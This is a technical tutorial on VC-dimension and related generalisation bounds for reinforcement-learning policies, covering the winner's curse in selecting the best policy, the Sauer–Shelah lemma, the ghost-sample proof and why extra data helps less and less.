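# VC-dimension generalisation bounds for policies, and the diminishing value of extra data in reinforcement learning

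## What a policy's training score says about its true performance

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee on how far a system's score on its training data can lie from its performance on new data. The best-known bounds come from VC theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis founded around 1970 for classification problems, such as sorting images into two kinds. Researchers have since extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. Developers there want to know how much they gain by collecting more training data. The bounds shrink slowly, roughly as √(log n / n) for n training samples. The actual gap can shrink fast even when the bound does not, so the slow rate does not show that extra data are of little use. Both the bound and the gap can also shrink without the system getting any better at its task. These differences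 between the bound, the gap and performance appear even with policies that only toss coins.

### Policies, episodes and risk

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. The agent might be a robot, a game-playing program or a large language model (LLM). For an LLM, the observation is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next piece of text. An episode is one run from start to finish. Each episode earns a reward, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the robot reaches the door and 0 if it does not. Training picks one policy from a policy class, which is the set of policies the designer allows, such as every setting of one neural network's parameters.

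Each episode begins from a situation drawn from a task distribution, which covers the situations the policy will meet in use and how often it will meet them. The theory assumes n independent draws from that same distribution. (LLM training often runs the model several times on each prompt, which complicates what counts as a draw. For now each sample is a fresh situation and a single run.)

The true risk of a policy π, written L(π), is 1 minus its expected reward on new draws from the task distribution. Its empirical risk, L̂(π), is 1 minus its average reward on the n training samples. The generalisation gap is L(π) − L̂(π). A policy that solves 80 of its 100 training tasks but would solve 70% of new ones has an empirical risk of 0.20, a true risk of 0.30 and a gap of 0.10. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also uses the difference between training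 and test performance as a measure of generalisation, following the practice in classification. A small gap does not imply good performance, since a policy that fails every task, training or new, has a gap of zero.

Kakade and Sun, in *Generalization in RL*, point out that classification is reinforcement learning with episodes one decision long and a reward of 1 for choosing the right label. Longer episodes are harder because a different policy may take the agent to states the recorded data doesn't cover. Data reuse is the ability to score every candidate on one fixed dataset. Chaudhry and Ren, in *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call it the key to generalisation in classification, and warn that reinforcement learning does not always allow it. The rest of this section assumes data reuse is possible. Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, describe one setting where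 it is. They fix a set of simulated scenarios, average each policy's reward over them, and search for the policy with the highest average.

### One policy, fixed in advance

Suppose a developer finishes a policy, freezes it, and only then draws n samples to test it on. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far an average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. For the rewards of this one policy it gives

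P( |L(π) − L̂(π)| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

Call the right-hand side δ, the failure probability one is willing to accept, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|L(π) − L̂(π)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With δ = 0.05 and n = 100, the bound is 0.136, so a policy that succeeds on 72 of 100 samples has a true success rate between about 58% and 86%. With a hundred times as much data (n = 10,000), the interval is ten times narrower: the bound is 0.0136, and a score of 72% puts the true rate between 70.6% and 73.4%.

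Hoeffding's formula uses nothing about the policy or the task except that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it has to cover the noisiest case, a policy that succeeds half the time. Even in that case, its margin at n = 100 is ±13.6 points, compared with about ±9.8 from the usual normal approximation. For a policy that succeeds 99% of the time, the approximation gives about ±2 points, while Hoeffding's margin is still ±13.6. The guarantee can therefore be several times wider than the typical error, even for a single frozen policy.

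### Keeping the luckiest policy

Training does not work like that. It looks at the scores first and keeps a policy because it scored well.

If 1,000 policies each answer yes-or-no questions by tossing their own fair coin, every one has a true success rate of exactly 50%. When they all answer the same 100 questions, the best score will typically be around 66%. That is 16 points above the true rate, though Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05 allowed a gap of only 13.6. The best policy's gap will exceed this limit in about 96% of repetitions, even though the guarantee is meant to fail in at most 5%. Adding questions doesn't fix this, because the limit shrinks along with the gap. With 10,000 questions, the best policy scores only about 51.6%, but the limit is 1.36 points and the policy exceeds it about as often as before.

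Abu-Mostafa uses an even simpler version in lecture slides. A fair coin tossed ten times has about a 0.1% chance of landing heads every time, but if 1,000 fair coins are each tossed ten times, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. Neither example contradicts Hoeffding's inequality, which, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) stress in *Understanding Machine Learning*, covers a rule chosen before the sample is drawn. Once the sample has been used to choose a policy, that policy's rewards on the sample no longer behave like fresh draws whose expected value is its true performance.

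Statisticians call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks, in a snapshot with 173 models. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and selection alone had inflated this by an estimated 0.9 percentage points. That is large enough to matter, since 7 of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller. Sorting noisy scores is enough to cause this inflation, even if no one has trained on the benchmark.

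The number of attempts also matters, and competitors may not get the same number. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of the public language-model ranking Chatbot Arena, simulates a developer who tests several private variants and publishes only the best, competing against a rival limited to one submission. The first developer's family of models can rank higher even though its average quality is lower.

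Selection inflates a policy's training score more when the sample is small and selection continues for many rounds. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites per round, and kept a rewrite whenever it beat the current instruction on a small selection set. They then scored the results on 600 held-out items. When the selection set had only 16 items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on the held-out items. With a set of 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. After adjusting for the starting instruction's own offset, they estimated average inflation of 13.6 points for 16 items, 7.2 for 64 and 1.7 for 256. If inflation fell as 1/√n, each fourfold increase in items would halve it. Inflation did roughly halve from 16 to 64 items, but it fell by a factor of about four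 from 64 to 256.

Resampling the same data does not always give an unbiased estimate of a policy's performance. In simulations of data-driven assignment policies, *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) found large biases when the same prediction model was used to choose a policy and to evaluate it. Training the evaluation models on bootstrap samples (random redraws from the original dataset) did not eliminate the bias, and with LASSO models it did not help at all. Xu and colleagues had more success using a bootstrap to estimate the size of the inflation and subtract it. When they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half, the correction cut the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

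Scoring a frozen policy on fresh data removes the bias, because it restores the conditions of Hoeffding's inequality, but the score is still noisy. When Hu and Tang scored the first and the current instruction on 64 unused items, the reported gain was right on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### A guarantee for every policy at once

Uniform convergence means that the gap between training score and true performance is small for all policies in the class simultaneously. This is a stronger requirement than a bound for one policy, and it makes training scores reliable because the gap is then small for whichever policy training picks, regardless of how training picks it.

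For a class of N policies the argument takes one step beyond Hoeffding. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Each policy has a chance of at most 2·exp(−2nε²) of showing a gap larger than ε, so the chance that any of the N does is at most 2N·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving as before gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every policy in the class,

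|L(π) − L̂(π)| ≤ √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ).

The only change is that N has appeared inside the logarithm, where it does surprisingly little damage. With δ = 0.05 the bound on the gap, in percentage points, is:

| Policies in the class (N) | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13.6 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 23.0 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 29.6 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 39.6 | 4.0 |

The luckiest of the 1,000 coin-tossers, with a gap of 16 points, is now within the limit of 23. A guarantee of 5 points requires about 2,120 samples for 1,000 policies and about 3,500 for a million, so having a thousand times as many candidates requires fewer than 1,400 extra samples.

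N is the number of policies that training *could* have returned, not the number it tried, and the designer has to fix that set before seeing the data. One of Hu and Tang's loops that runs for 20 rounds scores only 80 rewrites, but what the model writes in later rounds depends on which rewrites won earlier, so with other data it would have written different ones. The right N is therefore the number of instructions the loop might have produced, which is far larger than 80.

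The union bound is also looser than it needs to be. It adds up the failure chances of all N policies as if the failures never overlapped, but two policies that nearly always act alike will nearly always get lucky together. For the leaderboard's 173 models and 500 tasks, the formula allows a gap of 9.4 points, about ten times the inflation that Xu and colleagues estimated for the leaders. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because theirs is an average for the top position, while the bound has to hold for all 173 models, in both directions, 95% of the time. But part of the difference arises because the bound does not account for the models' tendency to succeed and fail on the same tasks, or for the fact that most of them are too far behind to win by luck.

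This kind of waste becomes serious for classes with adjustable parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that the finite formula still applies to them, because a computer that stores each parameter as a 64-bit number can represent at most 2^(64p) policies with p parameters. This makes ln N about 44p, so a 5-point guarantee for a policy with only 100 parameters would take nearly 900,000 samples. Most of those policies differ only in the last decimal places of some parameter and behave identically on any realistic sample. VC theory therefore counts distinct behaviours instead, which lets it handle infinite classes.

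### The best score is nearly the best policy

So far the bound has only limited how misleading a score can be. What a developer wants to know is whether the policy with the best training score is a good choice. Let g be the uniform gap, so that no policy's true and empirical risk differ by more than g. Let π̂ be the policy with the lowest empirical risk and π* the one with the lowest true risk in the class. Then

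L(π̂) ≤ L̂(π̂) + g ≤ L̂(π*) + g
≤ L(π*) + 2g.

The first and last steps use the uniform gap, and the middle step holds because π̂ scored at least as well as π* on the training samples. So the chosen policy is at most 2g worse than the best in the class. Doubling the finite-class formula gives √( (2/n)·ln(2N/δ) ), which Kakade and Sun present as the "Occam's razor" bound. With 1,000 policies and 10,000 samples, the bound is 4.6 points.

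The estimation error is how much worse the chosen policy is than the best in its class because the data were finite. It can be very different from the generalisation gap. The coin-tossers' winner had a gap of 16 points but an estimation error of zero, since all 1,000 policies were equally good. Similarly, if the training sample contains unusually easy tasks, every policy's score goes up by a similar amount, so the scores overstate performance but still rank the policies correctly. A small gap for every policy in the class guarantees a small estimation error, but is not necessary for one.

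### Three reasons a policy falls short

Estimation error compares the chosen policy with the best one in its class, but even the best one may be poor. A guarantee about this error is called agnostic because it does not assume that the class contains a good policy. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) describes agnostic policy learning as the weakest form of function approximation, meaning that it assumes less about the problem than the other standard approaches.

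Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the full shortfall into three parts. Suppose the best conceivable policy for some task would succeed 95% of the time, and the best one in the class 80%. The policy with the best training score truly succeeds 76% of the time, but the search stopped early and returned another that succeeds 73% of the time. The 15 points lost between 95 and 80 are approximation error: the class has nothing better to offer. The next 4 are estimation error. The last 3 are optimisation error, the price of an imperfect search. (This last term can be negative, since a search that stops early sometimes lands on a policy that scores worse in training and does better on new tasks.)

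More samples of the same kind are guaranteed to help only with the estimation error, and only by lowering the upper bound on it, so any one new sample may not improve the choice. In the example, unlimited data could recover 4 of the 22 points. The approximation error does not depend on n. A designer can reduce it by enlarging the class, but this raises the upper bound on the estimation error, which limits how far the class can usefully be enlarged. If the class contains every possible rule, any learning method that sees fewer than half of the possible inputs will do badly on some task, even though a perfect rule for that task exists. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove this as the "no free lunch" theorem.

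Optimisation error depends on computing time. Bottou and Bousquet distinguish problems limited by the number of examples from those limited by computing time. If examples are the limit, the search can run until its optimisation error is negligible. When computing time is the limit, a developer has to choose between optimising roughly on more examples and optimising precisely on fewer, and the first can be the better use of the time.

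In the instruction-rewriting loops, larger selection sets brought scores much closer to true performance, as the theory guarantees, but did not always improve performance itself. Held-out gains grew with the selection set on TREC, a question-classification task, but not on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In separate runs that scored every candidate on held-out items, Hu and Tang found that after the first round only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. Better instructions may have been scarce among the candidates, in which case ranking the candidates more accurately would help little.

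## How VC dimension replaces the number of policies

Suppose a delivery robot reads its battery charge and decides whether to recharge before it sets off. Each policy in its class has one adjustable number, a, and tells the robot to recharge whenever the charge is below a. Since a can be any real number, the class is infinite, and a bound that contains ln N gives no guarantee. But on three training episodes, with charges of 20%, 45% and 70%, most of these policies are impossible to tell apart. With any a between 20 and 45, for example, the robot recharges only at 20%. The whole class produces only four outcomes on these episodes: the robot recharges in none of them, at 20% only, at 20% and 45%, or in all three.

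Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) used this kind of counting in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* to prove that uniform convergence holds even for an infinite class if the class produces few enough distinct patterns on a finite sample.

### The growth function

Here, each episode is a single yes-or-no decision, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. A point is one such episode, made up of a situation and its right answer. A policy's outcome pattern on n points is its list of n rewards. The policies produce as many distinct outcome patterns as distinct lists of answers, because the answer and the reward on each point determine each other.

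The growth function, G(n), is the largest number of distinct outcome patterns that the class can produce on n points. The definition uses the largest number because the count depends on which points are chosen. If all three episodes had started with the same charge, the robot's policies would have produced two patterns instead of four. For threshold rules like the robot's, G(n) = n + 1, because the pattern depends only on how many of the n readings lie below a. Interval rules answer yes when the reading lies between two adjustable numbers. The readings that get a yes are therefore a run of neighbours or none, so G(n) = n(n + 1)/2 + 1. On 20 points, thresholds can produce 21 patterns and intervals 211.

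A class can produce at most 2^n patterns on n points, because each entry is either 0 or 1. The count is therefore finite, however many policies the class contains. But if G(n) is 2^n, ln G(n) grows in proportion to n, so a bound with ln G(n) in the numerator and n in the denominator does not shrink as n grows.

### Shattering and VC dimension

A class shatters a set of points if it produces every possible 0/1 pattern on them. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, and it is infinite if there is no largest one. Finding one shattered set of two points shows that d is at least 2. Showing that d is less than 3 requires proving that the class shatters no set of three points.

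Threshold rules have d = 1. The threshold a can be set on either side of a single reading, but no policy recharges at the higher of two different readings without also recharging at the lower one. Interval rules have d = 2, because an interval that contains the lowest and highest of three readings also contains the middle one.

If the robot also considers the length of the trip, a linear rule recharges when w₁·charge + w₂·distance > b, for some choice of w₁, w₂ and b. If each episode is a dot on a graph of charge against distance, a policy is a straight line with "recharge" on one side. Three dots that do not lie on one line can receive all eight patterns, because a line can separate any one dot from the other two or leave all three on the same side, and either side can be the "recharge" side. No set of four dots can receive all 16 patterns. If the dots form the corners of a four-sided figure,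 no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. If one dot lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. In either case lines produce 14 of the 16 patterns, so d = 3.

With p measurements in place of two, linear rules have d = p + 1. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* proves this with Radon's theorem, by which any p + 2 points in p dimensions split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. (The convex hull of a group is the smallest convex region that contains it.) No flat boundary can separate two groups that overlap in this way. The same chapter works out several of the other classes in this table:

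| Rule answers yes when the situation lies | Adjustable numbers | VC dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below a threshold on a line | 1 | 1 |
| in an interval on a line | 2 | 2 |
| on one side of a line in the plane | 3 | 3 |
| in an upright rectangle in the plane | 4 | 4 |
| in a convex polygon with k corners | 2k | 2k + 1 |
| in a convex polygon with any number of corners | no limit | infinite |
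| where sin(ax) is positive | 1 | infinite |

The last row shows that d is not simply a count of adjustable numbers, although the first four rows might suggest it is. If the readings 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 should get the answers yes, no and yes, then a = 101π works, because ax is 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, and the sines are positive, negative and positive. To fit any pattern on the n readings 10⁻¹, 10⁻², …, 10⁻ⁿ, we can add 10^i to 1 for each reading 10⁻ⁱ that should get a no, and set a to π times the total. When this a multiplies the reading 10⁻ʲ, the powers above 10^j contribute whole turns, which leave the sine unchanged. The power 10^j itself, if present, contributes half a turn and flips the sign. The remaining terms add up to less than 0.12π, too little to change the sign. One adjustable number is therefore enough to fit any pattern on arbitrarily many points.

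The recipe needs about one digit of a for each reading, but a computer can store only finitely many digits. Shattering d points takes at least 2^d different policies, so a class of N policies has a VC dimension of at most log₂ N. If a is a 64-bit number, the sine rules have a VC dimension of at most 64.

Often d is far below log₂ N. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) give the example of linear rules whose p inputs are all yes-or-no facts. The number of such rules is finite but at least 2^(p(p−1)/2), so log₂ N grows like p². Their VC dimension d is at most p + 1. For a fixed accuracy, the required sample size therefore grows like p² when calculated from N, but only like p when calculated from d.

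### From exponential to polynomial growth

Up to n = d, the growth function equals 2^n. Just above d it might be only slightly smaller, as it is for lines, which miss 2 of the 16 patterns on four points. What makes VC dimension useful is that a class that fails to shatter any set of d + 1 points falls further and further behind 2^n as n increases. According to the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class with VC dimension d satisfies

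G(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d),

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. Once n is at least d, this sum is at most (en/d)^d, where e ≈ 2.718. Thresholds and intervals reach the sum exactly.

For d = 3 and n = 20 there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 conceivable patterns. The sum allows at most 1,351 of them, and the simpler expression (en/d)^d gives a limit of about 5,950. Lines in the plane, which have d = 3, produce 382. Doubling n to 40 raises the number of conceivable patterns to about 1.1 trillion but multiplies (en/d)^d by eight.

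The proof removes one point at a time. If each pattern is a row in a table with one column per point, removing the last point deletes the last column, and rows that differed only in that column become identical. The original number of rows equals the number of distinct shortened rows plus the number of those that appear twice. In the robot's case, the rows are 000, 100, 110 and 111, where 1 means "recharge" and the columns run from the lowest charge to the highest. Deleting the last column leaves 00, 10, 11 and 11. There are three distinct rows, one of which appears twice, so the original number of rows is 3 + 1 = 4.

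The distinct shortened rows are patterns on n − 1 points, and their VC dimension is still at most d. For the rows that appear twice, it is at most d − 1. To see this, suppose they shattered some set of d points. Each of these rows occurred in the original table with both a 0 and a 1 in the deleted column, so the original class would shatter those d points plus the deleted one, which makes d + 1 and contradicts the definition of d. Writing B(n, d) for the largest possible number of patterns, this gives

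B(n, d) ≤ B(n − 1, d) + B(n − 1, d − 1).

Sums of binomial coefficients follow the same rule because of Pascal's triangle, so the lemma follows by induction. The bound (en/d)^d comes from multiplying the i-th term of the sum by (n/d)^(d−i), which is at least 1, and extending the sum to i = n. By the binomial theorem, the result equals (n/d)^d·(1 + d/n)^n, which is at most (en/d)^d because (1 + d/n)^n is at most e^d.

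Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a draft of their results in July 1966, announced them in a short note in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. According to Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013), the note stated a version of the lemma without proof, probably because of a three-page limit. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah are usually said to have discovered the lemma independently. Bottou suspects that the 1968 note and a review of it had reached other mathematicians and influenced their collaborators, but he grants that nobody can be certain. Sauer told him that the question came from Paul Erdős, who was visiting Calgary, and that he did not remember where Erdős had said it came from. Sauer's 1972 bound is tighter than the 1971 bound and is the best possible. The 1971 theorem allows one more term in the sum, which for d = 3 and n = 20 raises the bound from 1,351 patterns to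 about 6,200.

### Proving the bound for an infinite class

The finite-class argument added up failure probabilities over a list of policies. It doesn't work for a list with one policy per outcome pattern, for two reasons. First, policies with the same pattern on the training sample have the same empirical risk but can have different true risks. For example, the robot's thresholds a = 25 and a = 40 give the same results on all three training episodes but different results for a robot with 30% charge. Second, the list depends on which points the sample contains, while Hoeffding's inequality requires a policy chosen before the random draw.

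To deal with the true risk, imagine a second sample of n points from the same distribution, independent of the first. Nobody has to collect it. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, call it a ghost sample. Let L̂′(π) be a policy's empirical risk on the ghost sample. If some policy has a gap larger than ε on the real sample, single it out. The ghost sample had no part in this choice, so it works like a fresh test set, and the policy's empirical risk on it is probably close to the true risk. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance to limit how often an average strays, makes this exact: the two differ by more than ε/2 with probability at most 1/(nε²). If nε² is at least 2, that probability is at most one half. So at least half the time the ghost score lies within ε/2 of the true risk, and then the real and ghost scores differ by more than ε/2.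 It follows that

P( some policy has |L − L̂| > ε ) ≤ 2·P( some policy has |L̂ − L̂′| > ε/2 ).

The right-hand side no longer contains the true risk and involves only 2n points. The condition on nε² does not weaken the result, because for smaller ε the final bound is above 1 and so holds for any probability.

The next step is to pair each real point with a ghost point, toss a fair coin for each pair, and swap the two points if it lands heads. All 2n points are independent draws from one distribution, so swapping them leaves every probability unchanged. But it separates the randomness in which 2n points are drawn from the randomness in which sample each one joins. The proof can then hold the 2n points fixed and let only the coins vary. If a large difference between L̂ and L̂′ is unlikely for every possible set of 2n points, it is unlikely overall. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead averaged over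 every ordering of the 2n points, and the lecture notes *A second look at the theory of generalization* divide the points at random into two halves.

With the 2n points held fixed, the policies in the class produce at most G(2n) outcome patterns on them, and the coins don't change these patterns. Two policies with the same pattern get the same pair of scores however the coins land, so we only need to check one policy per pattern. This reduces an infinite class to at most G(2n) policies. The ghost sample had to come first because, while the true risk was in the formula, policies with identical patterns could still have different gaps.

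What remains is the argument for a finite class. For a single pattern, L̂ − L̂′ is an average of n independent terms, one for each pair. A term is the difference between the two outcomes in the pair, with a sign that depends on the coin, so it lies between −1 and 1 and has an expected value of zero. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the probability of a difference above ε/2 to 2·exp(−nε²/8). The union bound multiplies this by G(2n), and the ghost-sample step by another 2:

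P( some policy has |L − L̂| > ε ) ≤ 4·G(2n)·exp(−nε²/8).

This is the central inequality of the 1971 paper. Set the right-hand side equal to δ, solve for ε, and use the Sauer–Shelah lemma to replace G(2n) by (2en/d)^d. The result is the standard VC bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy in the class,

|L(π) − L̂(π)| ≤ √( (8/n)·( d·ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ) ) ).

Constants vary from text to text. Bousquet and colleagues, for example, use ln(2/δ) because they bound only how far the true risk can exceed the empirical risk.

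The corresponding bound for N policies was √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ). The new bound replaces N with G(2n), and the other main change is that the constant inside the square root rises from 1/2 to 8. This makes the new bound about four times as wide when G(2n) equals N. A factor of two comes from using a difference of ε/2 between the two samples, and another comes from the paired differences ranging from −1 to 1, while rewards range only from 0 to 1. The older bound is therefore tighter for a small finite class.

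In the finite-class formula, n appears only in the denominator. Here it also appears in the numerator, because more points give the policies more chances to differ from one another. The number of patterns can grow like n^d, and its logarithm like d·ln n. This is where the ln n in √(log n / n) comes from. The polynomial growth is essential, since 2^(2n) patterns would have put a term proportional to n in the numerator. (A more careful proof can remove the logarithm.)

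### What the guarantee promises

The probability 1 − δ refers to the draw of the training sample. If a hundred laboratories each collected their own n episodes and δ were 0.05, we would expect the bound to fail for some policy in at most about five laboratories and to hold for the whole class in the rest. A laboratory cannot tell from its sample whether the bound has failed. Greater confidence loosens the bound only a little, however, because lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises ln(4/δ) only from 4.4 to 15.2.

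"For every policy" has to come after "with probability at least 1 − δ". In the reverse order, the statement would only be Hoeffding's guarantee for one policy at a time, which holds for any class, including one with infinite d. The order is easy to get wrong. *Machine Learning* (Tang, 2026), a set of lecture slides, puts "for every" outside the probability in the formal definition of uniform convergence, though the argument that follows relies on the stronger version.

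The bound is also distribution-free, so the same formula holds for every task distribution. A developer doesn't need to know whether most of the robot's trips start with a full battery. The guarantee still assumes independent samples from the task distribution in which the policy will be used, so it doesn't cover a robot that trains in summer and works in winter, when batteries drain faster.

A bound that holds for every distribution may be loose for most of them, as Bousquet and colleagues point out. The looseness enters the proof when G(2n), the largest number of patterns on any 2n points, replaces the number on the points actually drawn. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also showed that, for a given distribution, uniform convergence holds exactly when the expected value of log₂(number of patterns on the sample), divided by n, tends to zero.

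If the sensor can report only ten values, the sine rules produce at most 2¹⁰ patterns however large the sample, so the ratio is at most 10/n and training scores become reliable as n grows. If the readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sine rules shatter practically every sample, so the ratio stays at 1. For any n, some policy in the class then gets a perfect training score but does no better than chance on new readings.

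The theorem also has a technical condition that excludes classes so irregular that some of the probabilities in the proof are undefined. Blumer and colleagues give an example with d = 1. Assuming the continuum hypothesis, one can arrange the numbers from 0 to 1 in an order in which each has only countably many predecessors. The class consists of all the "tails" of this order, where a tail is everything from some number onwards. For any finite sample, however large, some tail misses every sampled number but contains a randomly drawn number with probability 1, so its sample frequency is 0 when its true probability is 1. Blumer and colleagues add that practically every class of interest in machine learning satisfies the condition.

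### Why a finite dimension is necessary

The VC bound shows that a finite d is sufficient for learning. Blumer and colleagues proved that it is also necessary in Leslie Valiant's model of learning, where the right answers follow some unknown rule in the class and the training data contain no errors. They count a class as learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, one sample size is large enough for every distribution and every rule in the class. When d is finite, any method that returns a rule with no training errors will succeed, with a sample roughly proportional to d.

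The proof of necessity starts from a set of d points that the class shatters. Suppose every point is equally likely and the learner gets m samples. For any point missing from the sample, half of the rules that fit the data give yes and half give no, so whatever the learner returns, its error averaged over all the possible rules is at least (d − m)/(2d). With d = 1,000 and m = 100, that is 45%, hardly better than guessing. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any sample size there is a shattered set thousands of times larger, and the learner's expected error is nearly 50% or more for at least one rule on that set. The sine rules have only one adjustable number, but because their VC dimension is infinite, they are in this respect no easier to learn than the class of all possible rules.

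A class with infinite d can still be useful in practice. Convex polygons with any number of sides have infinite VC dimension, but Blumer and colleagues describe efficient ways to learn them from a sample whose size depends on how many sides the true polygon has. However, the developer can't choose a sample size that is certain to be enough without knowing something about the target.

### Partial rewards and more than two actions

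The proof needs yes-or-no decisions only because they give a reward of 0 or 1 on each point. A robot that chooses among five routes and either arrives or doesn't also produces 0/1 outcome patterns, so the bound applies with d computed from those patterns. The bound needs modification when rewards can fall between 0 and 1, or when a policy acts at random and is measured by its expected reward on each point.

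When rewards can be partial, the pseudo-dimension replaces d. It is the size of the largest set of points for which we can fix a reward level at each point so that, however the points are then marked "above" or "below", some policy in the class earns more than the level at exactly the points marked "above". This turns a partial reward into a series of yes-or-no questions about whether a policy earns more than some amount, and the resulting bounds keep the same general form with different constants.

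The Natarajan dimension measures how much the action choices of a policy class can vary when there are several actions. It is the size of the largest set of points to which we can assign pairs of different actions, one pair per point, so that for every way of picking one action from each pair, some policy in the class makes exactly those choices. With two actions it equals the VC dimension. A class with Natarajan dimension d and K actions produces at most n^d·K^(2d) patterns of actions on n points, so the number of actions adds only 2d·ln K to the logarithm of this bound.

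## Why the bound shrinks like √(log n / n), and what one more sample buys

For a policy class with VC dimension d = 10 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, the standard VC bound √( (8/n)·( d·ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ) ) ) gives these limits on the generalisation gap, in percentage points:

| Samples (n) | Bound on the gap | Reduction from the next 100 samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 73 | 2.9 |
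| 10,000 | 27 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 9.5 | 0.0043 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 | 0.00015 |

With 1,000 samples, a policy that succeeds on 90% of its training episodes might have a true success rate of only 17%. With a million samples, its true success rate is between about 87% and 93%. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) use a slightly cruder count of patterns, which gives a bound of 28.7 percentage points at n = 10,000, compared with 26.9 from the formula above.

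### The square root and the logarithm

The square root comes from averaging n independent rewards, because lucky and unlucky episodes partly cancel. If each reward has standard deviation σ, the total has standard deviation σ√n, and dividing by n gives the average a standard deviation of σ/√n. A policy that succeeds half the time has σ = 0.5, so its measured success rate is typically off by 5 percentage points after 100 episodes and by 0.5 percentage points after 10,000.

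The logarithm appears because the bound must hold even for the pattern with the largest error. Among M roughly normal errors, the largest is usually about √(2 ln M) standard deviations from zero. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the class can produce up to about e^86 patterns on the real and ghost samples together, so the largest error is about 13 standard deviations from zero. With a million samples, the limit rises to about e^132 patterns and the largest error to about 16 standard deviations, but the standard deviation is a tenth as large.

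(Thirteen standard deviations of 0.5 points make 6.6 points, only a quarter of the 27 in the table. The rest is mostly slack from the ghost-sample proof.)

Doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 samples lowers the bound from 26.9 to 19.7 points, a cut of 27%. Without the logarithm, the cut would be 29%. Halving the bound from its value at 10,000 samples takes about 46,800 samples, whereas a bound that shrank like 1/√n would need 40,000.

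The benefit of one more sample shrinks faster than the bound does. If we ignore the slowly changing logarithm, the bound is c/√n for some constant c, and its slope is −c/(2·n^(3/2)). With ten times as much data, each further sample should therefore lower the bound by about 32 times less. In the table the factor is 25 to 28, because the logarithm is not quite constant. Lowering the bound by one point takes about 890 more samples at n = 10,000, 27,500 at n = 100,000, and 1.2 million at n = 1,000,000.

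### Chaining removes the logarithm

Chaining is a method of proof that takes advantage of the overlap between similar policies, which the union bound ignores.

Chaining approximates each policy in stages. A small set of representative policies is enough to ensure that every policy in the class disagrees with some representative on at most half of the points. Larger sets reduce this to a quarter of the points, then an eighth, and so on. The gap of any policy is then the gap of a crude representative plus one correction per stage. At stage j, the two policies being compared differ on a fraction of roughly 2^(−j) of the points, so the correction has a standard deviation of order 2^(−j/2)/√n.

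The argument works because the number of representatives does not depend on n. *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2018) uses a bound by David Haussler to show this. If each policy may differ from its representative on up to a fraction ε of the points, the logarithm of the number of representatives is at most about d·(ln(1/ε) + 1.7), plus a small term. The largest correction at stage j is therefore of order 2^(−j/2)·√(d·j/n). Since 2^(−j/2) shrinks much faster than √j grows, the corrections from all the stages add up to a constant times √(d/n), with no ln n.

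Michel Talagrand obtained this rate in 1994. At this rate, a developer who wants a policy within ε of the best in the class needs a number of samples proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, notes that keeping the policy with the best training score achieves this sample count, and shows that the same count is optimal for classes whose rules may leave some inputs undefined.

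So the logarithm is not necessary, at least in the general case. Yet the bound that contains it is often the better one to calculate with, because the log-free bound can have a much larger constant. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, tracked the constants in one chaining argument, and their figure implies an expected gap of at most 60·√(d/n). For d = 10 and n = 10,000 that is 190 points, which is useless. With this constant, the log-free bound would become smaller than the standard one only beyond 10^195 samples. A more careful argument could probably reduce the 60 a lot.

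### The hardest task for a given sample size

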